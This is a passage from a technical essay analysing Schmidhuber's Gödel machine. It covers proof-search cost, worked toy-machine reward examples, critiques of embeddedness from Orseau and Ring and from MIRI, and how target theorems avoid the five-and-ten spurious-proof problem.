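steps, not counting the work of undoing changes, which takes about as long again at most. The machine may therefore run 268 million steps to find a proof that takes 1,000 steps to write. On a processor that runs a billion steps per second, that is about a quarter of a second. The agent with the empty fridge, at 1,000 steps per second, would need up to three days.

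As Schmidhuber (2004) points out in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, the last phase takes about half of the total search time, so restarting every technique in each phase wastes less than one might expect. Restarting can also help, because a technique may read the machine's inputs, which can change between phases. The same technique can therefore fail in phase 26 and produce a different, successful proof in phase 27.

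Schmidhuber proves that if some technique $w$ can produce a proof within $f(k)$ steps, where $k$ measures the difficulty of the task, then BIOPS needs at most $O(f(k))$ steps. The technique must meet its limit whatever time it starts. If $f(k)$ is twice as large for a harder proof, the bound on BIOPS's search time also doubles. The designer doesn't need to know which technique is best.

The hidden constant is $1/P(w)$. In the example it is 100,000, and it grows very quickly with the length of the technique. Suppose techniques consist of instructions from a set of 10, and the designer gives a technique of $n$ instructions probability $10^{-n}$. A technique of 5 instructions then has probability $10^{-5}$, as in the example. One of 20 instructions has probability $10^{-20}$, and if it also needs 1,000 steps, the search will take on the order of $10^{23}$ steps, or about three million years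 at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber states that the machine's lifetime has to be long enough to absorb the constant.

Unlike Hutter's algorithms, the Gödel machine can address this by rewriting its proof searcher, BIOPS. Schmidhuber argues that once the machine has found a useful rewrite early in its life, the limits of O() guarantees need no longer matter. This is true after the rewrite, but the unimproved searcher has to find the first proof, with the full $1/P(w)$ slowdown. If that takes longer than the machine's life, the machine never gets to improve the searcher.

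After a first success, the search can become faster even if the machine doesn't rewrite its searcher. The machine keeps the successful technique and spends half of its later search time on techniques that begin with it. It spends the other half on fresh techniques, which limits the harm if the earlier success turns out to be useless. Schmidhuber tested this method on ordinary problems instead of proofs about a machine's own future. His program first learned to write sequences of 1s followed by equally many 2s, then used part of what it had learned to find a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The earlier solution sped up the later search by a factor of 1,000, but the two problems came in a helpful order, and a program can quickly check a solution to either.

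### A price that doesn't control the search

BIOPS divides search time among the techniques, but the initial program sets a fixed fraction of the computer's time for the search as a whole. The computer alternates between solver and searcher, and each keeps its share for as long as the program stays the same. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the AI safety research institute MIRI, the computer scientist Bas Steunebrink remarks that because the two run in parallel, one could say the machine needs a third component, a scheduler.

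The scheduler in the initial program doesn't use equation (1). The utility accounts for the time taken by every cycle of search, but the machine uses this only inside proofs, to compare a rewrite with carrying on without it. It doesn't calculate at each moment whether the next thousand cycles of search are worthwhile, so the searcher gets the same share of the computer at 8.10 pm, when the shop is about to close, as at 3 am.

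Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory in which an agent decides whether to keep computing. It estimates how much a computation is likely to improve its choice of action, subtracts the loss from the delay, and computes only while the difference is positive. The estimates are rough and take time to make, so the agent will sometimes stop too early or too late. But it can stop based on an estimate, whereas the initial Gödel machine must first prove that stopping is better, using the same proof searcher it would stop.

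The machine uses the designer's guess at the split until it has such a proof, and can then change the split. Schmidhuber lists this change among the simplest possible self-improvements. It leaves the proof searcher intact and only adjusts the searcher's share of the time.

### A toy machine

An example with simple numbers shows how that guess reduces the machine's reward. The machine has a lifetime of 1,000,000 cycles and gives half of them to the searcher. The solver earns 1 unit of reward for every 100 cycles it runs. At cycle 200,000, the machine proves that a rewrite would double the solver's speed. Installing the rewrite takes 10,000 cycles, during which the machine earns no reward.

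By cycle 200,000, the solver has run for 100,000 cycles and earned 1,000 units of reward. After the installation, 790,000 cycles remain, and the solver gets half of them, or 395,000. It now earns 1 unit every 50 cycles, so it earns another 7,900. The machine's lifetime reward is 8,900.

Without the rewrite, the machine would have earned 5,000, so the rewrite was worth making. But the same solver, running on the same computer without a searcher, would have earned 10,000. The machine earned less than that even though it found a proof early and doubled its solver's speed.

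Even if the machine had found the rewrite at the start, it would have earned only 9,900, because the searcher would still have taken half of the cycles and cancelled out the doubling in the solver's speed. A rewrite at cycle 200,000 would have overtaken the plain solver if it had made the machine's solver about 2.3 times as fast, or if it had doubled the speed and also ended the search. The second option would have brought the total to 16,800, but the machine would have had to prove that giving up all further search was worthwhile.

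The result depends heavily on the initial split. In the example, the searcher needed 100,000 cycles of its own to find the proof. If it needs the same number under other splits, the totals are as follows.

| Share of cycles for search | Cycle at which the proof is ready | Lifetime reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 (too late) | 9,000 |
| 22% | About 455,000 | About 11,900 |
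| 50% | 200,000 | 8,900 |
| 90% | About 111,000 | About 1,900 |

The best fixed share of time for proof search is about 22%, which beats the plain solver by almost a fifth. With 10%, the proof arrives as the machine's life ends, so the whole search is wasted. With 90%, the proof arrives early, but the improved solver gets little time to run. To choose well, the designer would need to know how long the proof will take to find and how much it will be worth, which nobody knows before the search.

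The figure of 100,000 cycles is also optimistic. If each step takes one cycle, BIOPS can complete 15 phases in that time. A technique whose proof takes 1,000 steps to write would need a probability of about 3% to be sure of succeeding within those phases, so the designer would practically have to build the right technique into the machine at the start. With the probability of $10^{-5}$ from the earlier example, the search could take 268 times the machine's life, and the machine would most likely earn 5,000.

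A Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, but whether this keeps it from doing worse than its initial strategy depends on what counts as that strategy. If it is the whole starting program, solver and searcher together, the toy machine does better, since that program earns 5,000 if left unchanged and the rewrite raises the total to 8,900. Even in this sense, a Gödel machine is guaranteed not to do worse only if its axioms are true, and only on average, because equation (1) is about expected reward and a rewrite with good odds can still turn out badly.

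The claim is false if "initial strategy" means the solver as it was before anyone added a proof searcher, because that solver would have earned 10,000 on the same computer. This comparison was outside the proof at cycle 200,000, which covered only the futures open to a machine that already had a searcher and had run it for 100,000 cycles. The designer decided to start the search before there was any proof, and the search uses computing time from cycle 1.

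The designer can keep the loss small in some environments. Where reward is proportional to the solver's running time, as it is here, giving the searcher 1% of the cycles reduces the reward by at most 1% if it never finds anything, but the search takes 50 times as long as with an even split. Where there are deadlines, even a small share can cause a large loss. If the solver needs 14 minutes and 55 seconds of computing to decide to go to the shop, and the agent must leave within 15 minutes, a searcher with 1% of the cycles delays the decision by about 9 seconds, so the agent leaves too late and the shop is closed when it arrives.

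## Whether the machine's model of the world contains its own running

The toy machine could prove that a rewrite would be worth the time it took because its axioms describe its own running cycle by cycle. But axioms can describe a computer in great detail and still treat it as separate from the world and impossible for the world to alter. Schmidhuber's 2009 version refers to the future reward of "an embedded agent". Researchers now mostly use that term for an agent that is part of its environment, which computes the agent and can change it. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring argue that the Gödel machine isn't embedded in this sense because, like AIXI, it can't predict even in principle that something outside will change its code.

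Both sides have a point, because "embedded" covers at least five different things.

| Test | Verdict on the published design | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the machine's computation follow stated laws? | Yes | The transition function $F$ and the hardware axioms |
| Does computing use up the environment's time? | Yes | The environment's state updates in every cycle |
| Can the environment read or change the machine? | Only through outputs and inputs | The axiom for the instruction pointer, which has no exception for outside events |
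| Can the machine learn about its hardware? | No | The set of possible distributions, which covers only the environment's reactions |
| Is the machine's own end a possible event? | Yes, but partial damage isn't | The lifetime $T$, which can depend on actions, and axioms that hold in full until $T$ |

The tests about laws and time separate the Gödel machine from AIXI, which fails both, although Orseau and Ring name the two together.

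$F$ applies only to the machine, and the environment follows a separate distribution $\mu$. The axioms don't derive either from the other, although in reality the same physics governs the machine and its environment.

### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring start from that single physics and build up to it in two steps. They first put the agent's code and memory inside the environment, which can then rewrite both, while an outside device of unlimited power still runs the code. They call this a space-embedded agent. Next they remove the outside device, so that the environment also does the agent's computing. The result is a space-time-embedded agent, and the best one is

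$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is everything in the agent's part of the environment at step $t$, program and memory together, and $\pi_{<t}$ is the history of those contents before step $t$. The environment $\rho$ gives the probability that this history leads to the contents $\pi_t$. The utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ set how much each step counts and add up to 1 over all steps. The value $V$ is the weighted utility of the next step plus the value of what follows, averaged over the agent's possible next contents. The first line defines the starting program as the one with the highest value among those of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits.

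The formula contains no actions or observations. The environment $\rho$ changes $\pi_t$ both when the agent thinks and when a passer-by pulls out a memory chip. The environment also determines how much computing the agent gets, so the formula has no separate time limit.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, where a cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. The agent is a patch of cells. Its utility is 1 while a pattern inside it, called its "heart", stays intact, and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders can drift in from outside and destroy the heart. Suppose one starting program sits still and loses its heart with probability 0.5 at each step, while another dodges and loses it with probability 0.1. If only the next three steps count, with equal weight, the first program has a value of $(0.5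 + 0.25 + 0.125)/3$, or about 0.29, and the second has a value of about 0.81, so the formula selects the second.

Nobody inside the grid does this calculation. Orseau and Ring accept that only whoever writes the starting program makes a genuine choice, although the programmers are also part of the environment. In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant object that the approach defines an agent's intelligence through a kind of super-intelligent designer who considers reality from outside, while a real agent can't step out of the universe to work out how to think. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

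Orseau and Ring avoid self-reference by ranking finished programs from outside, and the best program may or may not reason about itself. Schmidhuber describes how a program could reason about itself while it runs. His Gödel machine is much less embedded than their design, but it includes a procedure that the agent can follow.

### Where the environment can get in

Orseau and Ring argue that a space-embedded agent can in principle predict that people will one day give it new sensors or more efficient code, and that the Gödel machine cannot make this kind of prediction. In a footnote they allow one exception. Outsiders could propose new code along with a proof that it would raise the machine's expected value, and the machine could check the proof and adopt the code. They call this a restricted form of external modification.

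In Schmidhuber's December 2003 version, the axioms may state that certain marked inputs are theorems from a teacher, which the machine can copy into its proofs without proving them. He warns that such help may be dangerous but expects it to speed up the search greatly. The teacher's message arrives as an ordinary input, and the machine's program determines what to do with it. An engineer who replaces a memory module, however, changes the machine without going through the proof searcher.

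Schmidhuber's equation for the hardware can represent the engineer's actions. The next state is $F(s(t-1), Env(t-1))$, and $F$ can depend on $Env(t-1)$ in any way. For example, $F$ could include a rule that bits 1 to 1,000 take new values whenever the engineer presses a button.

Under the example axioms, the environment can affect the machine only through the input $x$. The axiom for the instruction pointer has conditions only on the pointer's value, the jump flag and the lifetime. If they hold, the pointer rises by 1, whatever the engineer is doing. Schmidhuber describes the hardware axioms as covering the parts of the state other than $x$, and $x$ changes only when a program requests it.

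The proofs depend on this isolation. In the December 2003 version, Schmidhuber suggests that a proof technique could begin by proving what switchprog will contain at the named cycle $t_1$, and that the machine's program will still be the original one. Both proofs require that memory keep its contents when no instruction writes to it. Orseau and Ring are therefore right about the machine with these axioms, but they could have made a stronger claim. The machine not only fails to predict the engineer's visit but can prove that nothing of the kind will happen.

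Traffic in the other direction depends on which version one reads. In December 2003, the environment's next state may depend on the machine's whole state. In the 2006 and 2009 versions, it may depend on the machine's past outputs. (Both later versions also allow each hardware operation to affect the environment, so Schmidhuber may not have meant the narrower wording as a restriction.)

Letting an environment read an agent's code makes a large difference if the environment also gives rewards. Orseau and Ring point out that no agent can then do as well as every other in all environments, because for any agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1. An environment that receives only outputs can't single out a program this way, because it can't distinguish two programs that behave identically.

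An environment that can read the machine's whole state can also read its predictions. MIRI gives the example of a map of an unfinished road, whose builders look at the map and then build a route that makes it wrong. If builders did this with a Gödel machine's theorems, a machine with sound axioms could never prove which route the road would take in time for them to see the theorem, because they would then make it false. This isn't a paradox, but the machine would have to act without knowing the route.

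### When a sealed box is a good model

A computer can be part of the world and still satisfy Schmidhuber's hardware axioms. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study agents simulated by their environment, again with the Game of Life as an example. They define an agent's boundary as everything outside the agent that can affect its internal state over some fixed number of steps. They prove that if this boundary coincides with the agent's inputs, the agent behaves like an ordinary agent exchanging inputs and outputs with a separate environment.

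For a patch of 100 by 100 cells in the Game of Life, the boundary for one step is the surrounding ring of 404 cells, and for two steps it is 816 cells, because influence travels at most one cell per step. If the agent's inputs are exactly those cells, they include everything outside the patch that can affect it during those steps. With only the 100 cells along the top edge as inputs, a glider can come in from the left and the agent's own rules will seem to fail.

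The Gödel machine's reserved variables are meant to be such a boundary. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the design and calls $x$ and the clock the hardware-reserved interface, the only part of the state that a rewrite can't change. A real computer roughly fits this description if it has a metal case and a stable power supply, and Orseau and Ring say something similar of people, whose skulls protect them. The hardware axioms are therefore a good approximation most of the time, but they fail when something gets past the case.

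### An axiom with an exception for the engineer

A designer who expects visits from engineers could weaken the pointer axiom. Let $\mathrm{intact}(t)$ mean that in cycle $t$ nothing outside changes the machine except through $x$. The axiom becomes

$$\forall t\,\forall n: [\mathrm{intact}(t) \wedge C(t,n)] \rightarrow (\mathrm{string2num}(s_{1:64}(t+1)) = n+1)$$

where $C(t,n)$ stands for all the original conditions. Further axioms would describe when $\mathrm{intact}(t)$ is likely to be false, and what the memory will contain afterwards. None of this changes Schmidhuber's framework. $F$ already takes the environment as an argument, and equation (1) already averages over possible futures.

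Such a machine could use its predictions about outside changes. Suppose engineers are going to replace one of its subroutines in 500,000 cycles, and the machine has 10 million cycles left to run. It finds a rewrite of that subroutine that takes 10,000 cycles to install and then saves 1 cycle in every 100. The rewrite would save only 5,000 cycles before the engineers replace the subroutine, so it isn't worth installing. The machine would leave the subroutine alone under the weakened axioms, but under the original ones it would prove that the rewrite saves 100,000 cycles and install it. If there were only a 90% chance that the engineers would come, the expected saving would be 14,500 cycles and the rewrite would be worth installing.

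"Even in principle" is too strong, because the claim holds for the axioms Schmidhuber printed but not for the design, which accepts any axioms strong enough to prove target theorems. But the repair is harder than adding one condition would suggest, because the machine keeps its proofs in the same memory that outsiders can now change.

Schmidhuber argues that no incorrect theorem can get into a proof because only a few instructions can write there. This argument doesn't cover changes made from outside the program, such as by an engineer or a cosmic ray. Since check() looks only at the last line of a proof, an outside change that wrote one suitable line there could start a rewrite that hadn't been proved useful. The instruction state2theorem has a similar weakness, because it ensures that its own code won't disturb the bits it reads but doesn't guard against interference from other sources.

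A designer could make check() verify every line again before acting. That would catch most accidents, but the verifying code is also stored in memory. The machine might then prove that its memory is safe with a probability of 0.999999. That proof would be useful, but its evidence would still be stored in the same memory it describes as safe.

The exceptions also make proofs harder to find. If the axioms allow the environment to write anything anywhere at any time, with no limit on the probability, the machine can't prove much about its next cycle, let alone later ones. The designer therefore has to rule out most interference for the machine to be able to prove much. Changing the axioms doesn't answer this part of Orseau and Ring's objection. Their formula automatically covers every possible change to the agent, whereas a Gödel machine can account only for changes its designer thought of.

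### Ten years of building hardware

Orseau and Ring's agent can improve the computer it runs on through its actions. They also claim, in another footnote, that AIXI, AIXI(t,l) and the Gödel machine can neither predict nor control such effects "using their current definition".

This seems to contradict Schmidhuber, who sees no reason why a Gödel machine shouldn't augment its own hardware. His example is a machine that spends 10 of its 100 years building a faster computer from the physical resources around it. Which view is right depends on how the new computer relates to the old one.

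The machine could build a separate computer and use it as a person uses a calculator, sending problems through its outputs and receiving answers as inputs. The new computer would be part of the environment, so the environment axioms could describe how such computers behave, and the old processor would still run exactly as its hardware axioms state. In this case Schmidhuber is right, and the machine can predict and control what it gains.

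The machine could instead speed up its own processor. If the new processor has the same instructions and only a faster clock, the hardware axioms remain true, because they refer to cycles and don't fix how long a cycle lasts. However, events outside the machine would take more cycles. For the agent with the empty fridge, which runs at 1,000 cycles per second, the 15-minute walk to the shop takes 900,000 cycles. At twice the speed it would take 1,800,000. The designer would have to write the environment axioms to allow for this, which is possible. If the new processor had different instructions, the old hardware axioms would be false from the moment it was installed, unless they had covered both processors from the start.

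The machine could also move to the new computer entirely and switch the old one off. In the standard utility, equation (1), the rewards are inputs to the original hardware, and $T$ is the end of that hardware's life. The sum therefore stops when the old computer is switched off, and it excludes any rewards the new computer receives. A Gödel machine using equation (1) could never prove that a complete move was worthwhile on the basis of those rewards, however good the new computer was.

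Utility also depends on the environment, so a designer who thought of it could avoid this by defining reward as something in the world, such as the number of parcels sorted, whichever computer does the sorting. The Gödel machine has a fixed location, whereas in Orseau and Ring's framework the agent may drift away from the cells where it started, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may blur or disappear. They regard $\pi_t$ as a window onto whatever part of the environment the utility function depends on.

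### Heat, power and radiation

Even a machine that does not modify its processor affects the world by running it, because computing uses electricity and gives off heat. Orseau and Ring note that when an embedded agent calculates the consequences of its actions, the calculation already changes the environment it is about.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses a game that the MIRI researcher Nate Soares devised to illustrate this. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires an enormous computation, and a thermometer inside destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Soares objects that AIXI can't consider that thinking for longer might heat it up.

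Suppose cracking the box takes 2 billion instructions, every 100 million instructions warm the agent by one degree, and the box destroys its contents at ten degrees of warming. A Gödel machine with these facts as axioms could prove that it should take the single prize, because cracking the box would warm it by twenty degrees. The axioms would have to let the environment depend on how much the machine computes. The December 2003 wording permits this, since the instructions appear in the machine's state. Under the later wording, heat would have to count either as an output, which strains the term, or as an effect of hardware operations.

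The proof search produces heat too. If the machine runs 1.2 billion instructions while looking for its proof, the box destroys the prizes before the machine has decided anything. Reward axioms with a fixed penalty per instruction don't capture this properly, because they treat every instruction alike, but here the first 900 million have no effect on the prizes and the next 100 million lead to the loss of all of them.

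Wyeth finds the original game unconvincing because, he argues, a practical approximation of AIXI that controlled its own computations would learn from experience that certain computations go with certain temperatures. He prefers a case where the heat makes the hardware take actions that the agent didn't choose. AIXI wouldn't learn to expect this, because it plans its own decisions and never predicts them. In a simpler variant, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

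A Gödel machine with the published axioms would do the same, and would have a proof that it would behave properly. Schmidhuber's probabilistic hardware helps only if the error rate can vary from place to place, because a rate right for an ordinary room would be far too low for the reactor room. A probabilistic $F$ can depend on the environment, so the axioms could give each room its own rate. The machine could then prove that it should stay outside and lower a camera into the reactor room on a cable.

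### Being told and finding out

Someone must know the hardware's error rates before the robot starts, because the machine can only judge between possible distributions of the environment's reactions. If a robot's notes were garbled in the reactor room, it would learn nothing about radiation from the damage, and the notes might well contain a contradiction.

A natural remedy is a single set of hypotheses about the agent and the environment together. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an "embedded Bayesian agent" with a prior over such hypotheses, which lets it treat its own behaviour and its surroundings as connected. For a Gödel machine, each hypothesis would cover both a possible processor and a possible world, such as a damaged chip in a quiet room or an undamaged chip in a radioactive one.

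Results about AIXI suggest that this improvement has a drawback. Wyeth and Hutter examine joint AIXI, which predicts both its actions and its observations by the same method. They test it on a very simple environment that returns the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1, as its reward. Ordinary AIXI's predictor learns this rule easily, but on at least one sequence of actions, the joint predictor never settles on predicting that the reward will match the action.

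The sequence is a worst case, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions. When Wyeth and Hutter rescale the predictor so that its probabilities add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment in which the interaction goes on forever. Still, an agent with unlimited computing power can become worse at predicting a trivial world once it also has to predict itself. A Gödel machine that weighed hypotheses about its own chip would have the same kind of problem with far less computing power, and it would have to weigh them on that chip.

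### A life that ends but never frays

The Gödel machine can die, even though its memory is as separate from its environment as AIXI's. This makes it a counterexample to Orseau and Ring's claim that the agent in earlier frameworks is immortal because it is separate from its environment. Under Equation (1), Schmidhuber's gasoline-driven robot has a reason to stay away from cliffs, because no reward arrives after $T$.

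The robot can't represent falling off a small cliff and surviving with a tenth of its memory destroyed, because the pointer axiom holds whenever $t < T$. The axioms describe a processor that works perfectly through its last cycle and then no longer exists. A real robot mostly wears out piece by piece, and some of its most important decisions concern partial damage, such as whether to carry on with a failing memory module or spend a day replacing it. The weakened axioms would cover partial damage too. In the cliff example, $\mathrm{intact}(t)$ would be false in the cycle of the fall, and further axioms would describe what the damaged hardware does afterwards.

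Orseau and Ring's framework has no separate fact about whether the agent is alive. The heart pattern is either intact or not, and the utility function determines how much that matters. They list what it means for an agent to live and to die among the questions their framework lets researchers discuss formally. The Gödel machine's definition instead specifies its lifespan as a single number.

### Whether an agent fits inside its own head

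*Embedded World-Models*, by MIRI's Demski and Garrabrant, raises an objection that would apply to any set of axioms. An agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it, but an embedded agent is part of its environment, so an exact model would have to include a complete copy of the agent, which would leave no room for anything else.

A machine cannot store a full running record of everything it does. For example, a machine with a gigabyte of memory has 8 billion bits of state. At a billion cycles per second, recording that full state at every cycle for one second would take $8 \times 10^{18}$ bits, a billion times what the machine can store.

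The Gödel machine's axioms contain the rules and the starting program, but not the history that follows from them. A program can hold these axioms by the same trick that lets a program print its own source code. MIRI concedes that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

The environment doesn't have to fit inside the machine either. An agent that calculates with each possible world in turn needs enough memory and time for all of them. An axiom stating that the environment follows some computable distribution covers infinitely many worlds in one line. The machine can prove things about all of those worlds at once, much as a mathematician can prove that every even number greater than 2 is composite without listing them.

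There is still a limit on what the machine can do. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the size of an embedded agent's internal state bounds its capacity, so there are always patterns of behaviour it can't produce. An agent with 10 bits of internal state has 1,024 possible states. If its rules and input stay the same, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps, even if the best response to its world never repeats. They also prove that an agent in their setting does worse if it ever stops learning, but this result is for agents whose goal is to keep their behaviour both complex and predictable, which is not a goal that Equation (1) sets.

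According to MIRI, the more serious difficulty is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about consequences the agent hasn't worked out yet. A person who has watched a subroutine finish within 500 cycles on ten thousand inputs will be fairly confident that it always does, and may plan on that basis. The Gödel machine has those observations as theorems and the subroutine's full text in its axioms, so the answer may already follow from them, but the machine has no way to be 95% sure of it before finding a proof.

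Schmidhuber's uncertainty axioms don't fill this gap, because in ordinary probability theory the consequences of known facts also count as known. If the axioms imply that the subroutine always finishes in time, the correct probability is 1, however hard the proof is to find. MIRI adds that no computable way of assigning probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so a designer can't simply supply the missing probabilities. The machine's model of the world contains its own running in the sense that the facts about it follow from the axioms, but at any moment the machine can use only the facts it has already proved or observed.

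## How a rewrite is compared with continuing to search

A Gödel machine's proofs about itself serve one decision: whether to run the program in switchprog or carry on without it. The machine hands over control only after proving a target theorem, which Schmidhuber writes as

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\mathrm{switchbit}(t_1) = \text{'1'}),\, Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (\mathrm{switchbit}(t_1) = \text{'0'}),\, Env(t_1)]$$

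Here $u$ is the utility function, and $s(t_1)$ and $Env(t_1)$ are the states of the machine and the environment at cycle $t_1$. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for a replacement, so $s(t_1) \oplus (\mathrm{switchbit}(t_1) = \text{'0'})$ is the machine's state at cycle $t_1$ with switchbit set to 0 and every other bit unchanged. If the whole state were 0111 and switchbit were the last bit, the formula would compare 0111 with 0110.

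In words, the theorem is that the machine's state at cycle $t_1$ has higher utility with switchbit set to 1 than with switchbit set to 0, given the same environment.

The name switchprog doesn't appear in the formula. All target theorems have the same text apart from the number $t_1$, and each is about whatever program switchprog contains at cycle $t_1$. The proof therefore has to establish what that program will be.

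*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the statements the machine proves are comparisons of expected utility. An agent that instead acts once it has proved that an action achieves a set goal has no reason to prefer the better of two successful actions. The 2009 version also allows a weaker target theorem, with $\geq$ in place of $>$, so that the machine can adopt a rewrite after proving only that it is no worse than continuing to search.

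### What the old program would still find

The utility with switchbit at 0 includes the benefit of any rewrites that the old program would later find and make. Zhang and colleagues describe this side of the inequality as covering all the programs that the searcher could later put in switchprog. The proof must account for the possible value of these programs without having to list them.

For example, the toy machine has a lifetime of 1,000,000 cycles, and at cycle 200,000 it has a rewrite that would double its solver's speed. Installing any rewrite takes 10,000 cycles, during which the machine does nothing else. The table gives the reward it would collect from cycle 200,000 onwards.

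| What further search would find | Switchbit at 1 | Switchbit at 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,900 | 4,000 | +3,900 |
| The same rewrite again after 20,000 cycles, if the machine hasn't yet made it | 7,900 | 7,800 | +100 |
| A rewrite that triples the solver's original speed, after 50,000 cycles in either case | 11,450 | 11,350 | +100 |
| The tripling rewrite after 50,000 cycles, but only if the machine doesn't switch now | 7,900 | 11,350 | −3,450 |

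A machine that passes up a rewrite probably often finds it again, because it still has the same axioms and searcher. The target theorem then compares switching now with switching slightly later, so switching now to a rewrite worth 3,900 gains only 100 over continuing to search.

The last row describes a new program whose searcher would fail to find the better rewrite. The target theorem is false in that case, so a machine with sound axioms can't prove it.

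The uncertainty about which row applies is partly logical, so the machine can't simply give each row a probability and take the average. It must prove either that the bad rows don't apply or that further search could gain only a limited amount.

### Proving which utility is higher

Such limits are easy to find in some worlds. In the lever example, the solver is AIXI(t,l), which has begun its very long set-up phase, and the best policy is to press a lever forever. Suppose each press takes 10 cycles and earns 1 unit, and nothing else earns anything. Switchprog contains a loop that would start pressing 1,000 cycles after $t_1$. The old program couldn't start pressing for at least 50,000 cycles, because the set-up will last longer than that and the searcher would take that long to produce another target theorem and act on it.

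No program can press the lever more than once every 10 cycles. If the machine lives past cycle $t_1 + 50{,}000$, switching will therefore have given it at least 4,900 more presses. If it dies earlier, switching still gives it at least as many presses. The proof requires only some chance that the machine survives until the first press. It doesn't require knowing the machine's lifetime, the length of the set-up or any details of later rewrites.

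The December 2003 text suggests a general route to such proofs, in two steps. A proof technique first predicts parts of the machine's state:

$$(\mathrm{switchprog}(t_1) = \text{'011010'}) \wedge (p(t_1) = p(1)) \wedge \dots$$

$p$ is the machine's software, so $p(t_1) = p(1)$ means that the machine will still have its original software at $t_1$. The dots stand for anything else the argument needs. The second step is to prove that these conditions imply the target theorem, which then follows by modus ponens. In the lever world, the prediction would be that switchprog contains the pressing loop and that the old program is still setting up. The argument about delays would supply the second step.

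Schmidhuber specifies that the prediction leaves out the value of switchbit. A technique that predicted a 0 and then completed an otherwise usable proof would make its own prediction false, because check() would set the bit to 1. The comparison doesn't need a predicted value for switchbit, since it replaces the bit on both sides.

Schmidhuber also expects an easy proof for a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The time saved is easy to calculate. If the subroutine takes a tenth of the searcher's cycles and the rewrite takes 10,000 cycles to make, the machine recovers that time after 200,000 cycles of search.

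But the target theorem is about reward, and faster search increases reward only if it finds a useful rewrite. If it finds none, the machine has lost 10,000 cycles for no gain. To prove the theorem, the machine must therefore show that its later searches are worthwhile, which raises the question of whether it can trust its own later proofs. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) encountered this difficulty with agents of a similar design.

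Switchprog could instead give the saved cycles to the solver, whose reward is easier to predict. The installation would still delay every later rewrite by 10,000 cycles, so the proof would need to limit how much utility that delay could lose. These reservations follow from the definition of utility, and they make the claim less obvious than it first looks, though still plausible for particular worlds.

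### The five-and-ten problem

Every target theorem compares two courses of action, and the machine will take only one. If its hardware is deterministic and its axioms determine every input, the other course is impossible. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that there is not yet a satisfactory theory of how to evaluate an action that a deterministic agent will not take.

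*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the five-and-ten problem to show that a proof-based agent can go badly wrong here. An agent that cares only about money can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. It knows its own code and searches for proofs of statements of the form "If the agent takes the \$5, it gets $x$ dollars, and if the agent takes the \$10, it gets $y$ dollars." If it proves such a statement with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10.

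The trouble arises because, in standard logic, an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Let $P$ be the statement "If the agent takes the \$5, it gets \$5, and if the agent takes the \$10, it gets \$0." Suppose the agent finds a proof of $P$. It then takes the \$5 and gets \$5, which makes the first half of $P$ true. It doesn't take the \$10, so the second half is true as well. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true, and the agent's formal system can prove this.

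Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, covers this situation. If a suitable formal system can prove that $P$ is true whenever the system proves $P$, then it can prove $P$. So the proof exists, and an agent with enough time to search will find it and take the \$5. This can happen even if all the agent's axioms are true, and more search time won't prevent it.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Uncertainty often doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still reason the same way about that case.

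A Gödel machine could install a poor program if its target theorem used an ordinary "if". Suppose the program in switchprog would earn 10 units over the rest of the machine's life, while continuing to search would earn 4,000. Consider the statement "If switchbit is 1 at $t_1$, the remaining reward is 10, and if switchbit is 0 at $t_1$, the remaining reward is 0." A machine that acted on a proof of this statement would set the bit to 1, earn 10 and make the statement true. By the same reasoning as before, it could find such a proof.

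### Replacing the bit

The actual target theorem applies the function $u$ to two strings of bits without using an "if", and only one of the strings has to describe what happens. The machine can evaluate a state in which switchbit is 0 without assuming that the bit will be 0, just as someone with \$300 in the bank can work out the interest on \$400 without supposing that 300 equals 400. It therefore derives nothing from a false assumption. The two-step route does use an "if", but this is harmless because the machine must also prove the condition.

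A LessWrong post, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, proposes much the same remedy for the five-and-ten problem. The agent works out the payoff to a modified agent that always takes the \$10 in this situation, and compares it with the payoff to one that always takes the \$5. The proofs are then about programs whose choice is fixed, so a spurious proof cannot arise. The post's author had not tried this in a theorem prover.

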